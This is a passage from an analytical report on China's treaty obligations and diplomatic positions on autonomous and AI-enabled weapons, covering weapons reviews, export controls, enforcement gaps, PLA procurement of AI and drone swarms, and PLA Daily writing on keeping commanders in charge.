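These treaties do not cover every war that China might fight. Additional Protocol I applies between its parties, which include Japan and the Philippines but not the United States or India. If China attacked Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory, it could argue that the war was internal and therefore governed by Additional Protocol II, which forbids attacks on civilians but has no explicit rule on proportionality. However, most governments and lawyers regard the main rules on attacks as customary law, which would bind China in any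 of these wars.

### How the rules of attack apply to software

Legal duties fall on states and people, so a drone itself cannot break the law. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) included this point in its December 2025 draft, in wording that delegations had provisionally agreed on. The legality of using an AI-enabled weapon therefore depends on whether the people who use it can meet their own duties with it.

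The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, and it forbids weapons that they cannot aim at a specific military target. If a drone recognises tanks by their outline and also fires at tractors, its users may be breaking this rule. But the protocol sets no maximum error rate, so lawyers would have to argue over whether the drone mistakes tractors for tanks too often to be lawful.

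Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the expected military advantage. Software can count the people near a target, but the value of destroying the target depends on the rest of the battle. For example, destroying a vital bridge may no longer bring any advantage once the enemy has crossed it.

The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off an attack if they learn that it is not or that the harm would be excessive. The meaning of "feasible" is flexible. Algeria declared that it depends partly on the circumstances, according to *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Better sensors can therefore raise the standard, because a commander who could have checked live video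 before a strike will struggle to explain why nobody checked it.

China accepts that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to autonomous weapons. In its 2022 working paper, China listed all three among the principles that an acceptable autonomous weapon must respect.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies in peacetime. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A review can therefore approve a weapon with restrictions. For example, lawyers might approve a drone for use on the open sea but not in towns, where it confuses buses with troop carriers.

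The article does not specify a review method or a reviewing body, or require the state to publish anything. It also does not define "new", which matters a great deal for software because engineers can change what a drone attacks by sending it an update overnight.

China publishes very little about how it carries out the weapons reviews required by Article 36. In June 2026, Mako wrote for the Lieber Institute that China has not published review procedures as detailed as those of many Western states. China's National Defense Law affirms that the country observes relevant treaties, which covers Article 36 in general terms. China does not appear to have named the body responsible for the reviews. The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission is an obvious candidate because it manages weapons procurement, but that is a guess.

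Press reports about the PLA's equipment regulations focus on military performance. Global Times (2021) reported that analysts expected one set of regulations to give the PLA weapons better suited to combat and to replace obsolete ones quickly. In *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*, Chan described rules endorsed by Xi that give the PLA a direct say in the design, testing and assessment of weapons. Such testing could help military lawyers, who need to know, for example, how often a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Outsiders cannot tell whether PLA lawyers see such results or could stop a project.

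China's secrecy does not prove that it skips the reviews, and other states also disclose little about them. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the expert group on 2 September 2026 that some parties to the protocol lack review procedures while some non-parties have effective ones. The United States, a non-party, has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

At the CCW, China has criticised national legal reviews without proposing a common standard for them. In its 2016 paper, China acknowledged that reviews have "a positive role to play" but complained that they vary and bind nobody. That would be a good argument for shared rules on reviews, but China used it to argue for a protocol on the weapons themselves. Its 2022 paper doesn't mention legal reviews, though it suggests exchanges, through case studies and workshops, on reducing risk.

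Other states argued over the wording on reviews in 2026. The December draft said that states "should" conduct them "in addition to their legal obligations", and encouraged a voluntary exchange of practice. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the phrase about legal obligations because many states are already legally required to conduct reviews. In September, Britain said the exchange of practice was the most valuable part of the provision because it could build confidence in other countries' standards. Peru wanted to delete "as appropriate" from a later draft, in case states took it as permission to skip reviews.

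The chair then reworded the provision to allow for states' differing obligations. The United Nations transcript records Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stating that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations. That qualification protects Türkiye from a duty it never accepted, but not China, which accepted Article 36 in 1983. However, a voluntary exchange would not require China to show its reviews to anyone.

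### One drone, from design to strike

Suppose a Chinese state company builds a drone that searches an area for missile launchers and attacks them without human approval. China sells it to another government, which sends it over an enemy city. The drone finds a launcher on a railway wagon, at a station that both ammunition trains and commuters use.

| Stage | China's duty | What the law leaves open |
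|---|---|---|
| Development | Start a legal review | Whether a model made only for export needs one |
| Review | Determine whether some or all uses would be illegal | The method, the reviewer and the acceptable error rate |
| Export | Refuse if it knows the buyer would use the drone in atrocities; otherwise assess the risk | How much risk is too much |
| Attack by the buyer | Not to knowingly help with an unlawful attack | Whether poor safeguards in the design count as help |
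| Attack by the PLA instead | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | How long a drone may hunt without supervision |

Reviewers would want to know how often a drone confuses launchers with fuel tankers, and whether it detects civilians. If it doesn't detect civilians, China could still approve it for use in an empty desert but should not approve it for a city. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I refers to a weapon's "development", which suggests it covers weapons a state builds to sell. A government could argue that it must review only weapons its own forces might use.

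Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids China to authorise a drone sale if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the drone to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed at civilians. That standard is hard to meet, but China could hardly deny knowing if the buyer had bombed markets for a year and announced that it would continue. If the buyer has a bad record but promises to improve, Article 7 probably applies instead. It requires China to assess the risk of serious violations, consider ways to reduce it, and refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains, a term the treaty does not define.

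Chinese law adds a licensing system for military exports. According to Mako, the State Council and the Central Military Commission must approve these exports, and sellers need certificates identifying the end user and the intended use. The certificates record the buyer's promises but don't improve the software's ability to distinguish a launcher from a tanker.

The Arms Trade Treaty is also weak on AI because it covers combat aircraft, missiles and their parts but does not mention software. Governments generally count armed drones as combat aircraft, but if China sold a drone and later sent its targeting program as a download, the treaty might not cover the download. The expert group's September text is unlikely to close this gap. Armenia regretted that the draft of 3 September did not address transfers or the risk of weapons ending up with someone else, according to the United Nations transcript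 for that day.

The launcher at the station is a military target, and the station may be one too if the army's use of it contributes effectively to the fighting. The commuters are still protected as civilians. Suppose the commander launched the drone at five in the morning, when the platforms were empty, and it found the launcher at eight, with two hundred people standing nearby. Nobody can cancel the attack if the drone is out of contact. The better view is that launching it without a time limit or a means of recall was already a failure of precaution. The commander might argue that the estimate was reasonable at launch, but anyone who sends a drone to search a city for hours must expect more people to be out as the morning goes on.

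The buyer is responsible for that failure. China would share responsibility if, for example, Chinese technicians had knowingly supplied data for an unlawful attack. Mako raises the harder question of whether an exporter is responsible when it leaves out safeguards and can foresee misuse, which existing law does not clearly settle. If the PLA had launched the drone itself, China would have been bound by every duty in the table except those on exports.

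### Is the existing law enough?

Russia told the CCW's preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that these weapons could reduce humanitarian harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia is right that a massacre at the station would be unlawful whatever guided the drone. States disagree mostly about what should happen before the attack. Austria told the same meeting that states need legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches". Existing law does not specify how long a drone may search for targets, who must be able to stop it or how many errors a reviewer may accept. Two governments could review the same drone honestly and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would have to share its conclusion with the other.

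In an article on human oversight for the Lieber Institute, Mako argued that accountability is much harder to assign when a weapon has substantial but not full autonomy. A criminal court might find that neither the commander, who relied on the tests, nor the engineer, who never chose the target, had the state of mind that a war crime requires. Under Additional Protocol I, the state is still responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation.

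China has sided with those who consider existing law incomplete. In 2016 it called for a protocol "to fill the legal gap". In 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, it told the expert group that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

The ban China proposed in 2022 would fill very little of the gap in existing treaties, and China would leave the rules for all other autonomous weapons to each country. Russia similarly wants each state to decide how humans control these weapons. Austria has the better argument against this, because the existing rules already leave nearly all of those decisions to the state that wants the weapon.

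### Firmer than the diplomatic texts, but not always clearer

The treaties impose duties on specified parties. If the PLA adopted an autonomous drone without determining whether its use would be legal, China would plainly have violated Article 36. The 2021 position paper only recommends that "countries" ensure that new weapons comply with the law, so ignoring that recommendation would not itself be a violation.

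The treaty terms "excessive", "feasible" and "overriding" are as open to argument as "human control", but armies have applied the first two for decades and judges have interpreted them. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A lawyer could ask the same about a commander who sent a drone over a city, but no court has set a comparable test for "human control".

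The rule on scattered mines shows that states can be more precise when they want to be. They could, for example, set a maximum flight time for autonomous drones or a maximum failure rate for the mechanism that shuts them down.

### Who could enforce these duties?

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Nationalist government made a general declaration accepting it in 1946, but Beijing announced in 1972 that it did not recognise that declaration, and it has never made its own. The Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I and the CCW do not give the Court jurisdiction over disputes, and parties to the Arms Trade Treaty go to arbitration only by mutual consent. A state whose citizens died in an unlawful Chinese drone strike could claim reparation, but it could not take China to court over these treaties unless China agreed.

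The International Criminal Court tries individuals rather than states. China voted against the court's founding statute in 1998 and has not joined, partly because the court can try nationals of countries that have not accepted it. If a Chinese officer committed a war crime in Japan, which is a member, the court could charge the officer, but China would have no duty to hand them over. The Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, but China can veto a referral, as it and Russia did for Syria in 2014.

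Additional Protocol I offers a weaker remedy, a commission that can investigate alleged serious violations. The commission can act without a state's permission only if that state has accepted its authority in advance, as Algeria did in 1989 towards other states that had also accepted it. China has not accepted its authority, and states have hardly ever used the commission.

That leaves enforcement to China's own courts and officials. Chinese criminal law punishes soldiers who cruelly injure innocent residents in wartime, which covers a massacre more clearly than harm caused by a badly tested program. The Arms Trade Treaty requires annual reports on exports, but governments may omit sensitive national security information and need not include their risk assessments. Other governments can protest, impose sanctions or stop sharing technology. Any of these might hurt China more than a court judgment,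 but governments choose them for political reasons and often spare trading partners.

### Verdict on the six questions

1. **Legal form.** Binding treaties. The main rules of attack are also customary law.
2. **Who is bound.** China, including the PLA. Individual soldiers can be criminally liable for serious violations, and Chinese law extends the export controls to companies.
3. **The act.** To review new weapons, attack only military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians, take feasible precautions and refuse exports that China knows would serve atrocities.
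4. **Definitions.** Detailed for a few weapons, such as scattered mines. Terms like "excessive" and "feasible" are open but have a history of interpretation, while "overriding" has very little.
5. **Detection.** Outsiders can often see the damage an attack causes. They cannot see China's weapon reviews or export assessments unless China publishes them.
6. **Consequence.** An injured state would have a legal claim, but no international court could hear it under these treaties without China's consent.

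## Do China's positions restrain what its military builds and its companies sell?

No weapon the PLA has shown in public clearly breaches a Chinese statement on autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that the statements restrain the PLA, because they would permit almost any weapon an army is likely to want. PLA writers insist that commanders stay in charge of AI, but they give military reasons, and the Communist Party has political reasons of its own. The sharpest conflict between China's statements and its conduct concerns fake videos.

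### What the PLA has tried to buy

The most detailed evidence comes from the requests for proposals that the PLA publishes to attract bids from suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to help find and translate the documents, then read many of them and checked the original Chinese.

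Many of the requests are for decision-support software, which sorts information and suggests actions to a commander. Some of it would predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One requested system would control more than 80 airborne systems at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most targeting requests deal with finding, identifying and tracking targets, for example recognising people in camouflage or identifying submarines by their sound.

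These advertisements show what the PLA wants, which may differ from what it owns. Most offered little money and set a deadline of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, so they have the least evidence about the weapons that diplomats argue about in Geneva. The Chinese word for "target", *mubiao*, can also mean any object that a sensor detects, so the wording of the advertisements can be misleading.

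Contract awards are firmer evidence, since they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. They name 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which won more than once. The PLA has also tried to use commercial language models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

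The U.S. Department of Defense's latest annual study, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), is cautious for a rival's assessment. Officials wrote that the PLA was "still developing the military theory, doctrine, and operational concepts" for warfare built around AI. They described continued investment in unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. The study covers 2024, however, and the PLA has shown a good deal since then.

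Buying software that recommends targets does not breach any Chinese statement, because the officer who accepts a recommendation still makes the decision. China's papers, like the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, do not require the officer to understand the recommendation or to have time to question it.

### Fake videos

A few of the requests come much closer to contradicting Chinese policy. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, Xi opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation. Probasco and colleagues found a request for an "intelligent deepfake system", which would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace the faces of people in videos. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet.

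If the PLA used such a system to deceive a foreign public, it would breach the Initiative on any fair reading. Buying one is not a breach, because the Initiative opposes only certain uses. The PLA did ask for detection tools, and it could argue that it needs fakes to train them, but portable equipment in Tibet would help little with that. Beijing would probably point out instead that the sentence on disinformation is in a passage about respecting other countries' sovereignty, and that Tibet is part of China. It could make the same argument about Taiwan.

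### What the drone swarms have shown

China's military parade in Beijing in September 2025 focused on ground, underwater and aerial drones and on autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Displaying these weapons shows that they exist, but reveals almost nothing about what they can do without a human operator.

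Tests are more informative. In January 2026 state television reported a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. A single soldier could control more than 200 drones, while software divided up the tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch 14*. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said the drones could plan their own routes when an enemy jammed them, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Morris and colleagues thought it more significant that the PLA had made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements.

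In March, state television showed Atlas, a swarm of up to 96 drones made by the state-owned company CETC. Its engineers claimed that the drones could still complete the mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026).

Television footage can show that drones took off, flew together and hit something, but not how much of the mission the operators arranged beforehand or how the drones would cope with a capable enemy. CETC's own research institute warned in September that "hundreds of drones flying together" might look impressive without being effective in combat, according to Liang's (2026) Global Times article, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The institute claimed that Chinese swarms could already screen targets by themselves and recover from lost communications. But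 it conceded that they still needed to get better at detecting small targets against a cluttered background, and it complained of hype in the industry.

| Case | Public evidence | Claim or aim | Breach of a Chinese statement? | What lets it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes targets | Purchase requests | Faster, more precise strikes | No | No text sets conditions for relying on advice |
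| University swarm of 200 drones | Test reported on state television | Drones switch themselves to strike | No | One soldier in charge can count as human control |
| CETC's Atlas swarm | Demonstration on state television | Finishes its mission without a signal | Arguable | "Control" and "relevant weapon systems" have no definition |
| Swarm that keeps learning by itself | None | CETC's "next frontier" | No | The proposed ban requires four other characteristics as well |
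| Small strike drone with an AI camera | Advertisement | "Autonomous target recognition" | No | Nothing restricts recognition software |

Atlas is the hardest case for China's diplomats. In June 2026, three months after the broadcast, Ambassador Shen told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". If the engineers' claim is true, nobody could recall the drones once they had lost their signal. China could reply that the operator controls the swarm by setting its mission before launch, and no Chinese text rules that out. In Geneva that September, China asked that weapons have a means of deactivation only "as needed". Atlas fits that wording far better than it fits the 2021 request that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. The timing does not prove that the diplomats chose the wording to accommodate the swarm, and their stated concern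 was small drones.

CETC's plans for swarms that learn are in tension with China's proposed ban. The institute counts "autonomous learning and evolution" among five core capabilities of an effective swarm. A state company is therefore openly working towards something that resembles one of the five characteristics of a weapon China would ban. This is not a breach, because a weapon with only one of those characteristics would not be banned. But it suggests that armies may be more interested in weapons that learn in the field than critics of the Chinese definition have assumed.

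### What Chinese companies sell

Sellers have a reason to exaggerate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found a small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertising a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for a strike drone with 10-inch propellers. Software with that feature may only label an object as a tank, for example, and leave a pilot to choose the target and order the attack. The advertisement does not show that it does more. The institute thought the company was probably looking for PLA contracts, and there is no sign of a foreign buyer.

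Governments in the Middle East and Africa have bought China's best-known military drone exports, the Wing Loong and CH series, and used them in war, but human pilots fly these drones from the ground and decide when to fire. The most prominent claim about autonomous exports dates from November 2019, when Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones that they advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. Analysts linked his remark to the Blowfish, an armed helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan. There does not appear to be a public, well-documented case of an exported Chinese drone choosing and attacking a target by itself.

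Exported drones can do harm even when humans pilot them. In January 2020, a missile killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, and BBC journalists concluded that a Chinese-made Wing Loong II drone operated by the United Arab Emirates had fired it. No Chinese statement on autonomous weapons would have affected the sale of that drone, because a human pilots it.

If a Chinese company sold an autonomous swarm, the only relevant part of the 2021 paper would be its general request that countries limit proliferation. China's proposed ban also would not cover a swarm like Atlas.

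China does restrict drone sales in other ways. Since September 2023 exporters have needed licences for some high-performance drones and components, and they may not sell other civilian drones abroad if they know the buyer will use them for military purposes. These rules are binding domestic law, though investigators have continued to find Chinese parts in Russian drones. But the Commerce Ministry justified the rules mainly by national security, and the licensing thresholds concern features such as flight time, weight and equipment. A company could therefore make a drone much more autonomous without changing whether it needed a licence.

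### Why PLA writers want commanders in charge

The best evidence of restraint comes from PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Its articles therefore reflect what the institution is willing to approve. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim searched more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim found that the number giving the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

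Most of the increase came from the paper writing more about AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, while the share that reserved the final decision for a commander rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. PLA writers have kept repeating the principle as their enthusiasm for AI has grown, but they have not emphasised it much more.

In December 2026, a writer in PLA Daily was still calling human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war and holding that people bear the ultimate responsibility. A month earlier, another PLA Daily writer had warned that intelligent technology had embedded uncertainty in less visible ways at every stage of command rather than removing it.

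Lim found articles warning that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets, or score well in evaluations and perform badly elsewhere. An army that believes this has good reason not to let software fire unsupervised. But PLA writers usually treat bias and poor data as engineering problems, which the PLA could address by improving its software without using less of it.

After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a PLA Daily commentary also called the adoption of AI "inevitable" and urged the PLA to integrate it faster (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*). This is compatible with the Defence Ministry's warning in March 2026 against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, since an army can adopt AI quickly and still keep people in charge. But the ministry was publicly criticising American conduct, while the commentary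 was telling Chinese officers what to learn from it.

No published PLA regulation or doctrine appears to cite China's diplomatic positions on military AI, and no weapons programme is known to have been cancelled because of them. This is only limited evidence that the positions do not restrain the military, because the PLA publishes little about its internal rules, and an officer who dropped a project to avoid embarrassing China's diplomats would be unlikely to say so publicly.

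### Does the Party explain it better?

The Party's wish to control the army explains most of what PLA writers say about human command. Inside a PLA unit, a Party committee oversees major decisions and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, as DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) explains. A machine or an officer making important decisions alone would bypass that supervision.

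Modern drones make such close supervision a disadvantage. From July to November 2026, PLA Daily ran at least four articles supporting more freedom for frontline commanders. Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote in October that troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities while they sought approval "level by level". They proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat, but that large operations should stay under central command. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) found the same tension in Chinese military writings, between some PLA researchers' wish to delegate and Beijing's preference for centralised political control.

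In November two air force researchers, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, praised Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield system. Its users can strike without asking for further approval if a superior has already delegated the authority and the target is inside their assigned area. Xu and Feng were writing about soldiers, but an army would also assign an area and delegate authority in advance to a drone that searches for targets by itself, so the same argument could justify letting the drone strike without further approval.

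The Party's distrust of its officers could even encourage the use of AI. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Xi's purges have made those weaknesses worse. By Lim's account, five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 have gone, leaving only Xi and a discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim suggests that Xi is betting on technology to make up for the loss.

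Purges could also make the software less reliable. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and decision-support tools would then work from false reports. A commander might remain formally in charge while relying on advice based on those reports. Lim found no PLA Daily article that connected purges to unreliable software, possibly because nobody could publish one.

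Lim finds that PLA Daily writers defend human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control, which seems to count against the Party explanation. But Lim cautions that operational and Party reasons are hard to separate in the PLA, and the kind of control these writers defend is more revealing than their vocabulary. They are mostly concerned with who commands an operation and who answers for it, while states in Geneva argue about recalling a weapon, limiting the area it operates in and protecting civilians. The PLA writers' kind of control suits a Party that wants to control its generals, and it would let a swarm hunt for targets as long as the right officer had released it.

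### Do positions that bind nobody still matter?

Probasco and colleagues think Washington and Beijing are unlikely to make binding commitments on decision-support systems, but they still favour talks, which could help establish minimum technical standards and norms. Zhu, the Tsinghua researcher, argued similarly for dialogue in 2021. The working definition of September 2026 gives the case for talks some support, because after years of non-binding papers China accepted wording that covers far more weapons than its own definition. It is too early to expect any effect on Chinese weapons design.

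Concern for China's reputation seems to have had little effect. Beijing probably does want to look responsible, as analysts such as Megha Pardhi think. But state television has shown engineers boasting about drones that need no signal, which officials would have reason to stop if they were afraid of looking hypocritical. Either they see no conflict with China's diplomatic position or they expect little criticism for it.

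Other governments could make more use of it by quoting Shen's statement alongside the engineers' claim. So far the Defence Ministry has been quicker to invoke human control against Washington. This fits Kania's suspicion that China's position on autonomous weapons is partly "legal warfare", meant to put pressure on democracies. Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter, had the opposite worry, that declarations on responsible AI would entrench Western dominance. Both concerns are reasonable. But a government that keeps accusing its rivals of breaking a principle will find it more awkward to abandon that principle.

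The most plausible restraint comes from inside the PLA. Lim treats the newspaper's position on human command as an institutional commitment, whether or not individual officers believe in it. Anyone who proposed taking commanders out of major decisions would have to argue against years of articles that the Central Military Commission had approved. That pressure could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it would come from military doctrine and the Party, and China's papers for the UN would add little to it.

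The strongest objection is that the diplomatic positions require China to give up almost nothing. Of the five cases in the table, only Atlas even arguably conflicts with a Chinese statement on weapons, and China has a ready answer. Even a sincere promise cannot restrain an army if it permits everything the army is working on. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach, because most of what they know about the swarms comes from state television and the manufacturers, and the procurement documents that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online.

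### The United States and Russia keep the same freedom

The Pentagon's rules regulate autonomous weapons but do not ban them. American forces also use an AI system called Maven for targeting. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil to give its workforce commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Russia rejects any new binding rules. Either country could field a swarm like Atlas without contradicting its stated position, as long as the Americans followed their own review procedures.

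Those procedures are the main difference. The United States has published its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use. An American legislator or journalist can ask whether a particular weapon went through that review. China does not appear to have published an equivalent, so its critics can cite only general principles.

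A PLA planner can also reasonably object that if China gave up swarms that work without a signal, the United States and Russia would still be free to build them. This is a good argument for a treaty that binds all three, but it does not explain why China asked for a weaker text in Geneva.

### Verdict on the six questions

1. **Legal form.** The PLA's published view on human command is officially approved opinion. China's export licensing is binding domestic law, but it does not regulate autonomy.
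2. **Who is bound.** PLA commanders, who answer to the Party, and companies that need an export licence. The diplomatic positions bind neither.
3. **The act.** To keep a human commander in charge of major operations and responsible for them. No published Chinese rule limits how freely a drone may choose targets during a mission.
4. **Definitions.** Too loose to exclude any of the systems China has shown. The most important gaps are "control" and "relevant weapon systems".
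5. **Detection.** Outsiders can study tenders, broadcasts and exported drones. They cannot see how the PLA's software behaves in combat or who approves its targets.
6. **Consequence.** Some embarrassment abroad if a weapon contradicts the diplomats. An officer who lost control of one would have more to fear from the Party.
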